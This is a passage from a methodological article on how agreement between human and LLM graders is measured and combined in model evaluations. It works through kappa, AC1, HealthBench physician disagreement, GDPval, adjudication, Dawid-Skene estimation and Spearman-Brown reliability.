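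The reported counts suggest that the low kappa was informative. One evaluator assigned four trials to the community category, another assigned six, and the third assigned none. The 84% matches the share of trials on which all three agreed (48 of 57), which leaves nine disputed trials. The ten community labels were spread over those nine trials, so two evaluators agreed on a community trial exactly once. The AC1 of 0.88 doesn't show how rarely they agreed on that category. But kappa's 95% interval ran from −1 to 1, so it couldn't establish how poor the agreement was either.

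AC1 is also a weak test of grading skill, because it can be high even when graders guess. Two graders who each marked a random 95% of criteria as met, without reading anything, would agree 90.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.90.

For rubric grading, kappa is usually more useful than AC1, because evaluators want to know whether graders can tell which responses fail. But a low kappa at an extreme pass rate may depend on only a few failures. If the graders in the table's last row had agreed on one of the five responses each failed, kappa would have been 0.16 rather than −0.05. Readers can see this from the two-by-two table or from a separate F1 for each verdict, but not from kappa or AC1 alone.

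### An estimate for HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas also give the physicians' overall pass rate, 77.0%, so the 22.5% of HealthBench cases on which physicians disagreed can be converted into an approximate kappa. A case here is one criterion applied to one response. Treating every case as if it had two graders with the same pass rate gives:

chance agreement = 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646

κ = (0.775 − 0.646) ÷ (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

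This is an approximation from published totals, because some cases had three to five graders. A case with more graders has more chances of a split, so 22.5% somewhat overstates how often two physicians disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas also counted the share of physician pairs who disagreed, so a two-to-one split counts as 2/3. Using their model, they estimate an average of 22.0%, which would raise kappa to about 0.38.

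The same totals imply that a second physician agrees about 85% of the time when the first marks a criterion as met, but only about 51% of the time when the first marks it as not met. Physicians were thus much less consistent about failures than the overall agreement of 77.5% suggests.

The two physicians in *JHealthBench-L* agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, slightly less often than the graders in HealthBench, but their kappa was much higher at 0.51. Their kappa was higher because chance agreement was lower, at about 50% compared with 65% in HealthBench. Percent agreement alone would therefore rank the two in the wrong order on how well graders agree in telling passes from failures.

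### Criteria, responses and rankings

Graders can agree on individual criteria, on the scores of whole responses, or on the ranking of models. Agreement at one level doesn't guarantee it at another. In the invented example below, two graders apply two equally weighted criteria to each response.

| Model | Task 1 score (A / B) | Task 2 score (A / B) | Average (A / B) | Matching verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
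| P | 1.0 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 1.0 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 2 of 4 |
| Q | 1.0 / 0 | 0 / 1.0 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 of 4 |
| R | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 0.5 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 2 of 4 |

Graders A and B agree on each model's average score, so they rank the three models identically. But their scores differ on all six responses, and they match on only 4 of 12 verdicts, for a kappa of −0.33.

The two LLM judges that graded research reports in Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* showed a milder version of this. Both ranked Google's agent first, OpenAI's second and xAI's third. They agreed on individual criteria 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. For each agent, the rank correlation between the two judges' scores across questions was between 0.54 and 0.82. The matching rankings are weak evidence of reliability, since two random rankings of three agents would match one time in six.

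A developer who uses verdicts to find a model's faults needs graders to agree on individual criteria, while a leaderboard can tolerate errors that cancel out, provided it compares enough models for a matching order to be meaningful. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, reports macro F1 for individual verdicts and, separately, rank correlations between its final scores and expert assessments of 72 reports. Those correlations were 0.70 to 0.75 by Kendall's measure and 0.78 to 0.83 by Spearman's, so a Kendall figure from one paper isn't comparable with a Spearman figure from another.

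Evaluators who measure agreement on criteria can pool all verdicts into one table and calculate a single kappa, or calculate kappa for each criterion and average the results. Rao and Callison-Burch give the example of an easy criterion that 80% of responses meet, with a kappa of 0.9, and a hard one that 5% meet, with a kappa of 0.2. The average is 0.55, but they put the pooled kappa near 0.85.

Pooling can also inflate kappa. If both graders guessed at random on each criterion but kept the pass rates of 80% and 5%, kappa would be 0 on each. With equal numbers of verdicts on the two criteria, the pooled kappa would be about 0.58, because both graders would pass the first criterion often and the second rarely.

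Part of the HealthBench estimate comes from the same effect. In Borgohain and Mariathas' analysis, differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variance in physicians' verdicts. Without that variance, the kappa for telling good responses from bad ones on the same criterion is roughly 0.25.

### Confidence intervals that resample whole tasks

An agreement figure from 100 tasks would have been somewhat different with another 100. Evaluators can use a bootstrap to estimate how different. They draw 100 tasks at random from the original 100 with replacement, so that some tasks appear more than once and others not at all, and calculate kappa on the result. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the kappas as a 95% confidence interval.

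The draw should take whole tasks, with all their verdicts, because verdicts on the same task are rarely independent. If two graders read a response differently, they may disagree on several criteria. Suppose graders agree on 78% of 1,100 verdicts, from 100 tasks with 11 criteria each. Treating the verdicts as independent gives a margin of error of about ±2.4 percentage points. If disagreements within a task have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,100 verdicts are equivalent to about 370 independent ones, and the margin is ±4.2 points.

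Assuming that verdicts are independent can determine whether a result looks real. In another *Autorubric* experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch added five scored examples to a judge's instructions for grading chemistry answers. Accuracy over 819 verdicts rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 verdicts and made 32 correct ones wrong. A standard test that assumes independence would give a p-value of about 0.02, which many papers would report as significant. The researchers chose not to run that test because each student's answer produced several verdicts, and they reported the gain without claiming significance.

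To compare two rubrics, evaluators can repeatedly resample the tasks, using the same sample for both rubrics, and calculate the difference in agreement each time. Han and Kim did this 10,000 times in their test of clarified criteria. For news summaries, alpha among the LLM judges rose by 0.069 (interval 0.046 to 0.092), while agreement with human experts changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021). The 320 summaries, each scored on four qualities, came from only 20 news articles, and bootstrap intervals based on so few groups are often too narrow.

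Resampling tasks also keeps the same graders, so the interval describes how much these graders would agree on other tasks. Agreement between a different pair of graders could fall well outside it.

### Statistics that coincide, and what to report

Papers often report several agreement statistics, but much of this is repetition when verdicts are only "met" or "not met", as Rao and Callison-Burch show in their survey of 24 papers on LLM judges. For such verdicts, Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient always have the same value, so reporting more than one of them adds no evidence. In their table of 100 verdicts, all five are 0.408.

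Spearman's correlation is Pearson's applied to ranks. With two possible verdicts there are only two ranks, so ranking relabels the verdicts and leaves the correlation unchanged. Kendall's correlation compares pairs of outputs. The graders put 40 × 30 = 1,200 pairs in the same order and 10 × 20 = 200 in opposite orders. The difference, 1,000, is also the numerator of phi.

Kappa is slightly lower than phi in that example, at 0.400, because the human and the judge have different pass rates. The further apart the pass rates are, the further kappa falls below phi. With several judges, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are also nearly identical on two-verdict data. For a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6 with three judges and 100 outputs, alpha is about 0.001 higher.

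None of these figures shows whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. In the table, the judge wrongly passes 20 criteria and wrongly fails 10. A stricter judge that wrongly passed 10 and wrongly failed 20 would have the same percent agreement, kappa, macro F1 and correlations. The first judge is much worse for a criterion about dangerous advice.

Rao and Callison-Burch end with a checklist of eleven practices, in substance:

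1. State the type of grade (two verdicts, ordered grades, preferences and so on) before naming a statistic.
2. With two verdicts, report at most one of the five correlations that coincide.
3. Report percent agreement together with a measure that takes pass rates into account, preferably kappa.
4. Publish the two-by-two table, or at least precision (how many of the judge's "met" verdicts were right) and recall (how many of the truly met criteria it found).
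5. When a grader gave every output the same verdict on a criterion, show the counts and mark the statistic as not applicable.
6. State how ties, invalid outputs and "cannot assess" verdicts entered the calculation.
7. Report how often each of these occurred.
8. If the calculation leaves them out, report what share of the verdicts remains.
9. With three or more categories, state how much each kind of disagreement costs.
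10. State whether the figure pools verdicts, averages over criteria or compares whole responses.
11. With several judges, choose one measure of agreement among them and publish each judge's table.

Most of this requires only counts that evaluators already have. The list has no separate entry for confidence intervals, although elsewhere the paper recommends resampling whole items. The list also assumes that the human verdicts are reliable, which the paper acknowledges is doubtful for subjective tasks.

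### Labels such as "substantial" agreement

Many papers describe kappa in words using a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. A kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". On this scale, the graders who agreed on 90 of 100 verdicts have substantial agreement at a pass rate of 50%, moderate agreement at 90% and poor agreement at 95%.

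The label also depends on the statistic. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports one set of personality disorder ratings with a kappa of 0.565, labelled "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, labelled "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the scale to AC1 because kappa and AC1 aren't comparable.

By convention, a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67 indicates acceptable reliability, and at least 0.80 indicates good reliability. Whether a grading method meets these thresholds can depend on the task. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three LLM judges checking factual correctness had an alpha of 0.68 on answers to questions, which is acceptable, but only 0.55 on summaries, which is not.

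High agreement between graders doesn't guarantee that their definition is sound. The three judges in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* had "substantial" agreement with one another on which errors an agent had asserted. Their agreement with the study's original judge was only 0.355 to 0.414, because that judge had also counted errors that the agent merely attributed to a teammate. The high kappa among the new judges reflects their shared definition, and the planned comparison with human labels had not yet been done.

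Comparing graders with qualified people doing the same work is more informative than using a fixed label. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* compares each of three senior physicians with a reference based on the other two, then tests whether its LLM judge does about as well. The judge passes if its macro F1 reaches the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% interval includes their mean. The second condition is too generous because a smaller sample widens the interval, which makes the condition easier to meet. Requiring the lower end of the interval to be above a level set in advance would remove the advantage of a small sample.

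Evaluators can also score the models with each grader's verdicts separately to check whether the disagreement changes their conclusions. The two *Autorubric* judges had a kappa of 0.53, which counts as "moderate", and Google's research agent scored higher than OpenAI's with both. The lead was 7.2 points and statistically significant with one judge, but 3.9 points and not significant with the other.

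## How much human experts disagree, and why

Evaluators usually check an LLM judge against human experts, so disagreement among the experts limits how precise that check can be. To reduce the disagreement, evaluators need to know whether it comes from harsh and lenient graders, badly written criteria, unclear tasks or real differences of professional opinion. HealthBench provides the most detailed evidence because OpenAI published each physician's verdicts, not just a combined grade.

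### Splitting the variance in HealthBench verdicts

In February 2026, Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one criterion with one response. Of these cases, 94.1% had exactly two graders. All the cases use 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, so the results may not hold for the thousands of other criteria, each of which physicians wrote for a single conversation.

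A variance decomposition divides the variation in a set of scores among its possible sources. Borgohain and Mariathas code each verdict as 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", and the average in their model is 0.758. The model adds an offset for each physician's general leniency and another for how easy each criterion is to meet.

If a physician passes criteria 5 percentage points more often than average, and a criterion is met 15 points less often than average, the expected verdict is 0.758 + 0.05 − 0.15 = 0.658. If the physician marks the criterion as not met, the actual verdict is 0, and the residual, the part that neither offset explains, is −0.658. The model estimates the variance of the physician offsets, the criterion offsets and the residuals over the whole dataset, and each variance is divided by the total to get its share.

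| Source | Variance | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The typical offset, which is the square root of the variance, is about 7 percentage points for physicians and 17 for criteria. A noticeably lenient physician therefore passes perhaps 83% of criteria, compared with 76% for an average one. Such differences between physicians cause little of the disagreement, though. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the verdicts of seven outlying physicians, the share of disputed cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

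They also tried a version in which each physician could be strict on some criteria and lenient on others. This halved the share of variance attributed to the criterion and left the residual unchanged. Differences in how individual physicians apply particular criteria may therefore account for about 8% of the variance, roughly three times as much as differences in general leniency.

### What the residual contains

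Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% residual as a combination of pattern noise and occasion noise, two terms from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Pattern noise is a grader's particular reaction to a particular case, and occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgment from day to day.

The 81.8% also includes real differences between good and bad responses, because the model has no term for the response being graded. If two physicians agree that a response fails an easy criterion, both verdicts still leave a large negative residual. The 81.8% is therefore neither the share of verdicts that are noise nor a rate of disagreement.

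The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of how much of the residual comes from disagreement. When two verdicts on a case differ, one is 0 and the other is 1, so the variance within that pair is 0.5. About 22% of pairs differ, so the average variance within a case is about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. General leniency accounts for only 0.004 of that 0.11. Subtracting the other 0.106 from the residual leaves about 0.042. By this estimate, more than a quarter of the residual is variation between responses that physicians agree about.

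Leniency doesn't explain the rest of the disagreement. Nobody can divide it into pattern noise and occasion noise, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of this remaining disagreement. They base this on a study in which pathologists who reexamined the same breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis of atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) only 53% of the time. Atypia is unusually hard to diagnose, so the estimate for HealthBench is little more than a guess.

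### Which cases divide physicians

Borgohain and Mariathas then analyzed whether physicians disagreed on a criterion, rather than whether a physician marked it as met. Knowing the criterion now explained only 3.6% to 3.9% of the variance, or 6.9% in a model designed for yes-or-no outcomes. Some criteria are much harder to meet than others, but knowing which criterion is being graded does little to predict whether physicians will disagree.

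Wording had a detectable effect on disagreement. Three language models classified the criteria as factual, procedural or normative (calling for a value judgment). Physicians disagreed more often on normative criteria, but wording and length together explained only about 1.2% of the variation in disagreement. That low percentage is weak evidence that wording doesn't matter, because there were only 34 criteria to compare and the share labeled normative ranged from 71% to 91% depending on the model.

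Medical specialty explained even less of the disagreement. Physicians disputed 20.8% of family medicine cases, 24.1% of emergency medicine cases and 25.0% of ophthalmology cases. The specialties differed slightly more than they would by chance, but none of the 300 pairwise comparisons was significant by itself. Physicians also disagreed about as often inside their own specialty as outside it. Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician received, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

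They were no more successful at predicting disputed cases from the text. Their best model used simple features such as word counts. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, it correctly identified the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They didn't test whether a capable language model could spot disputed cases if asked directly.

The quality of the response was a better predictor of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by average pass rate and found that disagreement peaked on borderline responses. Physicians split on 1.9% of cases where the pass rate was above 94%, but on 38.5% where it was below half. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a pass rate near 100% leaves almost no room for a split. When the researchers excluded the case in question from the quality calculation, the relationship held but explained only 3.0% of the variation.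 The evidence is also weaker for bad responses than for good ones, because the lowest group combines mediocre responses with terrible ones.

The most useful result concerns missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled 8,526 of the cases by the kind of uncertainty in the conversation.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share disputed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
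| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | (reference) |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds of a dispute are the disputed cases divided by the undisputed ones. They are 0.39 (28.0 ÷ 72.0) when context is missing and 0.15 (13.2 ÷ 86.8) when there is no uncertainty, a ratio of about 2.55. Genuine medical ambiguity made almost no difference, although the interval is also consistent with a modest effect in either direction.

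An invented example suggests why. A user asks whether it's safe to fly after surgery but doesn't say which operation or how long ago. One physician imagines a minor procedure last month and accepts a reassuring answer, while another imagines chest surgery last week and rejects it. If the user had asked about a screening test on which the evidence is mixed, both physicians could have checked whether the response included that fact.

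Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that evaluators could reduce disagreement by closing such gaps. This would probably help, but the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, about as much as the identity of the criterion does. Cases about seeking context had the highest disagreement rate of any theme (30.0%), so some of the labels' effect could come from the criteria that apply when information is missing.

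Filling every gap would also defeat the purpose of conversations that test whether a model asks for missing information. For these, the rubric's writer can leave the question vague and state what a good response should do, such as ask when the operation took place.

### Expert agreement in GDPval

Experts also disagree when they compare whole pieces of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals based the tasks on their own work, and the average task took an expert seven hours. The outputs included spreadsheets, slide decks and design files.

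For 220 of the tasks, graders from the relevant occupation received the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human expert. Comparisons took more than an hour on average, far longer than in *JudgmentBench*.

Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement averaged 70.8% between two human experts and 65.7% between an expert and an automated grader based on GPT-5. They scored each grader's verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the human's work. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores, so if one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, that counts as half agreement.

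These figures are not corrected for chance. The researchers considered kappa and Krippendorff's alpha less applicable because the three scores are ordered, but weighted kappa and alpha can both handle ordered scores. Two graders who each chose at random, half the time for the model and half for the human, would agree 50% of the time, and any other random split they shared would produce more agreement. On kappa's scale, the experts' agreement is therefore at most (0.708 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or about 0.42.

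Correcting for chance also makes the automated grader look further behind the experts. Its agreement rate was five percentage points lower than theirs, but its agreement above the 50% expected by chance was only about three quarters of theirs (15.7 points against 20.8).

GDPval's 71% agreement is for pairwise choices and HealthBench's 77.5% is for rubric grades, so the two shouldn't be compared directly. A HealthBench physician decides whether a response meets one stated requirement, while a GDPval expert picks a winner after weighing accuracy, formatting, style and relevance. Two experts might agree about every fault in a report and still disagree about which faults matter most. After correcting for chance, agreement on the two benchmarks is much closer, with a kappa just under 0.4 for HealthBench and at most 0.42 for GDPval. Experts agreed more on PRBench, another professional benchmark,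 with a kappa of 0.589, so neither figure is typical of all expert grading.

As with HealthBench's borderline cases, experts agreed less when the choice was closer. They agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easiest to tell from a human's. This kind of evaluation is therefore least reliable in the most interesting case, when a model is about as good as the expert it is compared with.

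### Graders in published health-care studies

HealthBench and GDPval used far more graders than most evaluations. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people graded language models' answers. Forty-seven used five graders or fewer, including 22 that used only one or two. In 51 studies, all the graders were clinicians from a single specialty. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes similarly small panels in research on patient information, typically two to five clinical experts.

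Yang and colleagues use "reliability" to mean whether people can trust a model's answers, and they don't count how many studies measured agreement between graders. Of the 24 studies in a narrower review, *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes*, ten reported an agreement statistic, five described only a way of reaching consensus, and nine reported neither.

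There is even less evidence on grader training. Yang and colleagues found studies that listed insufficient training as a limitation, along with graders who interpreted the same criterion differently or struggled to tell neighbouring grades apart. They recommend training and practice rounds before the real grading, but don't report how many studies held them. In an earlier review of 142 studies, *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) couldn't tell whether graders were adequately trained, because the papers rarely described the training.

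Tam and colleagues counted how many studies blinded their graders, meaning that graders didn't know who or what produced an answer. Graders were blinded in 41 studies and unblinded in 20, while 80 studies didn't report whether they were blinded. In the diabetes review, six of 24 studies reported full blinding and four reported partial blinding. Some studies may have blinded their graders without reporting it.

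*Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) covers 137 studies, of which 64.5% relied on subjective judgment to define a successful answer. Poor reporting of this kind therefore matters more than it would if most studies graded against an objective standard.

### What training, calibration and blinding can remove

Training teaches graders what each criterion means, usually with examples. In a calibration round, graders mark the same few outputs independently, compare their verdicts and agree on how to apply the criteria. Both can remove disagreement caused by misreading the rubric or by personal habits of strictness. HealthBench suggests that making physicians equally lenient overall would improve agreement only a little, and that getting them to apply particular criteria the same way would improve it more.

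Neither method can supply information that a task leaves out or stop a tired grader from missing a sentence. Using more graders per output can average out such mistakes, and the number needed depends on how consistent each grader is.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) shows how much experts can still disagree after careful preparation. Six mental health clinicians, each with at least eight years of experience, took part in training and calibration. Three of them then graded each of 90 simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user, without knowing which chatbot it was. They rated five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot guided the user to human care, as best practice, suboptimal, potentially harmful or not relevant. After every 30 conversations, the researchers checked how well the clinicians agreed and gave them general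 feedback in case their standards had drifted.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.82, and it changed little over the three batches. All three clinicians gave the same rating 74.7% of the time. In 27.5% of the disagreements between pairs of clinicians, one chose "best practice" and the other chose "high potential for harm", the two extremes of the scale.

The rubric's design may explain some of these extreme splits. The worst fault in a conversation determines its rating, so if only one of two clinicians notices that the chatbot never gave a crisis line, their ratings can land at opposite ends of the scale. Bentley and colleagues had no untrained comparison group, so the study can't show how much disagreement the training removed. All six clinicians also worked for the company that developed the benchmark, and graders from elsewhere might have agreed less.

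Good preparation doesn't guarantee a high agreement statistic. In *Beyond accuracy*, an evaluation of language models for postpartum care, three clinical experts completed calibration and then graded answers blind. Their intraclass correlation (ICC) was still poor for correctness and safety on questions taken from guidelines. The researchers suggest this was because most answers scored highly, which left only subtle differences to judge. This is consistent with the ICC's formula, which gives a lower value when answers vary little, even if graders' scores are close.

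Calibration can also create agreement without making grades more accurate. Graders who discuss their verdicts may adopt the most senior person's view, including that person's mistakes. Evaluators can partly guard against this by having an outside expert review the agreed rules. They should also measure agreement on new outputs that the graders mark independently, because agreement reached through discussion doesn't show that graders would agree when working alone.

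Blinding graders to the model's name addresses bias more than disagreement. If every grader expects a famous model to do well, they may all grade it generously and agree closely. Hiding the name could then make the grades fairer while lowering agreement.

Hiding which model produced an output is also hard to do completely. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files in GDPval but left the style and content unchanged, which could still reveal the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Evaluators could ask graders to guess the source of each output after grading it, which would at least show how often the blinding failed.

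### Disagreement as error and as information

Many evaluators treat disagreement as error. If a response's score depends on which physician grades it, the score partly reflects the physician. Errors in the experts' grades also affect the results of anything evaluators compare with those grades. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a calculation that when experts reproduce their own reference labels only 70% of the time, an AI system's measured agreement with those labels can range from 40% to 100%.

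Other researchers argue that disagreement is information that evaluators should keep. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty made this case in 2015, tracing disagreement to ambiguous content and vague guidelines as well as to differences between people. OpenAI attributes the disagreement in HealthBench partly to differences in physicians' tolerance of risk. One physician may want a response to tell anyone with chest pain to go to hospital, while another may worry about needless visits. If evaluators record only one of those views as correct, a model loses points for giving the answer that the other competent physician would prefer.

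Which of these readings is right depends largely on whether physicians would stand by their verdicts. The disagreement was error if a physician would reverse their verdict next week or after noticing a sentence they had missed, but it probably reflects a real difference in professional judgment if they would repeat the verdict after hearing the other side. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore make repeat grading by the same physicians their first priority for further research.

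When a task leaves out context, physicians who fill the gap with different assumptions may each be right about the patient they imagined. Their disagreement is useful for judging the task but much less so for judging the response, so evaluators have good reason to fix the task or the criterion. Disagreement over a plain fact, such as whether a response states the correct dose, is almost always error. The case for keeping disagreement is strongest for criteria about caution, emphasis and tone.

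Evaluators can store each grader's verdict and report a model's results separately for disputed and undisputed cases. But two verdicts per case are weak evidence of how divided a profession is. If 20% of physicians would fail a response, two chosen at random would both pass it 64% of the time and split 32% of the time. They could also split if half of physicians would fail it, so evaluators who want to use disagreement as information need more graders per case than HealthBench usually had.

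## Combining several grades into one verdict

To reach a consensus grade, evaluators can count votes, take an average, have the graders discuss their grades, send disputes to a senior grader, or estimate how reliable each grader is. The same grades can give noticeably different scores under different methods.

### Voting and averaging

Under a majority vote, a criterion counts as met if more than half of the graders mark it as met, so it earns the same points whether the vote is three to nothing or two to one. Averaging the grades preserves that difference, since a criterion that two of three graders pass earns two thirds of its points.

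Suppose a third person had graded the answer about a child's fever, which the first two graders scored 0.4 and 0.8, and had agreed with the second on every criterion. A majority vote on each criterion would give 0.8, while averaging the three scores would give 0.67. Averaging is the natural choice for numerical grades, but one extreme grade can change the result a lot. Grades of 8, 8 and 2 average 6, a grade nobody gave. The median is 8, which ignores the low grade, but that grade may have come from the only grader who noticed a serious fault.

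The Marquis de Condorcet published the argument for voting in 1785. If three graders are each independently right 80% of the time, all three are right 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five graders, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

These figures assume two possible verdicts, equally accurate graders and independent errors. Voting also helps only if graders are right more than half the time. If a common misconception means that each grader is right about a criterion only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more graders lowers that further.

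### Discussion and adjudication

A majority vote leaves out the graders' reasons. If one grader spots a dangerous dose in the last line of a response and the other two miss it, the majority verdict will be wrong, though a short discussion would probably correct it. But discussion can also spread one grader's mistakes to the others, as it can in calibration, so evaluators should record each grader's verdict before the discussion starts.

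In adjudication, a senior grader decides the cases on which the first graders disagree. Two independent graders who are each right 80% of the time will agree on the right verdict in 64% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 4% and split in the other 32%. If the adjudicator is also right 80% of the time, the final verdict is right in 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 89.6% of cases. A majority vote of three such graders is equally accurate, because a third vote can't change the result when the first two agree. Adjudication needs an average of 2.32 grades per case instead of three.

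An adjudicator who is right about 95% of the disputes would raise the share of correct verdicts to 94.4%, slightly better than five ordinary graders voting. The 95% may be optimistic, since disputed cases tend to be the hard ones. The adjudicator also never sees the 4% of cases on which both graders made the same mistake, so it's worth sending some undisputed cases as a check.

It is less clear whether the adjudicator should see the earlier grades. Slator's *Google Translation Evaluation 2025* reports on research in which people reviewed error marks that earlier raters had left on translations. The researchers planted some false marks. Most reviewers deleted them, but a minority kept around 80% of them. The research also found that reviewers who started from the marks of a good automatic system did better work than those who started from nothing. A sensible compromise is for the adjudicator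 to write down a verdict before reading the other graders' reasons.

### Estimating each grader's error rates

Votes and averages give every grader equal weight, even if one is careful and another passes almost everything. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each grader's error rates when nobody knows the true grades. Its data came from anaesthetists who used a four-point scale to rate 45 patients' health before surgery. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) reproduces the data.

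For a criterion with two verdicts, the method works like this:

1. Guess the true verdict for each response, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate how often each grader passes responses that meet the criterion and how often each passes responses that don't.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each response meets the criterion.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

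In an invented example, graders A, B and C mark 400 responses on one criterion. The last column gives the result of the Dawid–Skene model.

| Verdicts | Responses | Majority vote | Average | Probability that the criterion is met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three pass it | 149 | met | 1 | 0.98 |
| A and B pass it, C fails it | 45 | met | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| C and one of A and B pass it | 42 | met | 0.67 | 0.77 |
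| Only A or only B passes it | 90 | not met | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Only C passes it | 9 | not met | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| All three fail it | 65 | not met | 0 | below 0.01 |
| Overall pass rate | 400 | 59% | 60% | 50% |

In the final estimates, half of the responses meet the criterion, and each of the three graders passes 90% of those. A and B each pass 40% of the responses that don't meet it, while C passes only 10%.

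For a response that A and B pass and C fails, step 3 multiplies the share of responses in each group by the probability of each grader's verdict:

if met: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0405

if not met: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.0720

probability of met = 0.0405 ÷ (0.0405 + 0.0720) = 0.36

The majority vote and the average give this response the same result as one that C and A pass. Dawid–Skene puts this response below 0.5 and the other above it, because a "met" from a lenient grader is weak evidence. The first round starts from the majority vote and still gives this response 0.76, but further rounds lower it to 0.36.

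Even without an answer key, the pattern of agreement is evidence that C is the better grader. C agrees with A on 70% of responses and with B on 70%, but A and B agree with each other on only 67%, although they have the same pass rate. Kappa is 0.40 between C and each of the others, and 0.27 between A and B. If A and B often passed bad responses, but not the same ones, that would produce this pattern.

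If the estimates are correct, the majority vote is right for 88.2% of responses, and the more probable verdict under the Dawid–Skene model is right for 91.4%. Using grader C's verdicts alone would give 90.0%, so most of the gain comes from identifying the best grader.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that a biased grader can still provide a lot of information once an annotation model has estimated the bias. A grader who passes 90% of responses whatever their quality has no effect on the result. The model also attaches a probability to every verdict, so an evaluator can send the uncertain ones to an adjudicator.

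The method makes strong assumptions. Each grader must behave the same way throughout, and graders' errors must be independent once the true verdict is fixed (*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, 2021). The model also ignores that some responses are harder to grade than others, and it treats ordered grades as unrelated categories, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes. On a five-point scale, it needs 20 error rates for each grader, which take many grades to estimate.

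The model can fit the data well even when its assumptions are false. With three graders and two verdicts, it has seven unknowns: two rates per grader and the share of responses that meet the criterion. The eight possible patterns of verdicts provide only seven independent counts, so the model can match a table like the one above perfectly even if A and B share a misunderstanding. A fourth grader would provide some spare data for testing the assumptions, but a sample of responses with carefully checked verdicts would be better.

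### How many graders an average needs

For numerical scores, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k graders from the intraclass correlation (ICC) of one:

reliability of the average = k × ICC ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

Borgohain and Mariathas cite an ICC of 0.43 between clinicians who graded language models' answers. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.69 for the average of three such graders (1.29 ÷ 1.86), 0.79 for five and 0.88 for ten. The first few extra graders therefore help most. An evaluator would need six graders to reach 0.80.

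The formula assumes that graders are interchangeable, their grades equally noisy and their errors independent. It applies only to outputs that vary about as much as those used to estimate the original ICC. More uniform outputs would need more graders to reach the same reliability.

The starting ICC is itself an estimate, often from a small pilot. *PainterBench* (2026), which scores drawings made by language models, handles this well. It aims for a reliability of 0.75 and bases the number of ratings on a pilot with 30 drawings. The researchers used the lower end of the pilot's ICC estimate, which required 12 ratings of each drawing's creativity, while the central estimate would have required only about seven.

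### When graders make the same mistakes

Spearman–Brown can't reveal errors that graders share, because it treats any pattern common to their scores as a real difference between responses. If every grader overrates long answers, their scores will agree more closely, the ICC will rise and the average will look more reliable.

A similar formula gives the cost of shared errors. If the errors of k graders have a correlation of r, the graders carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

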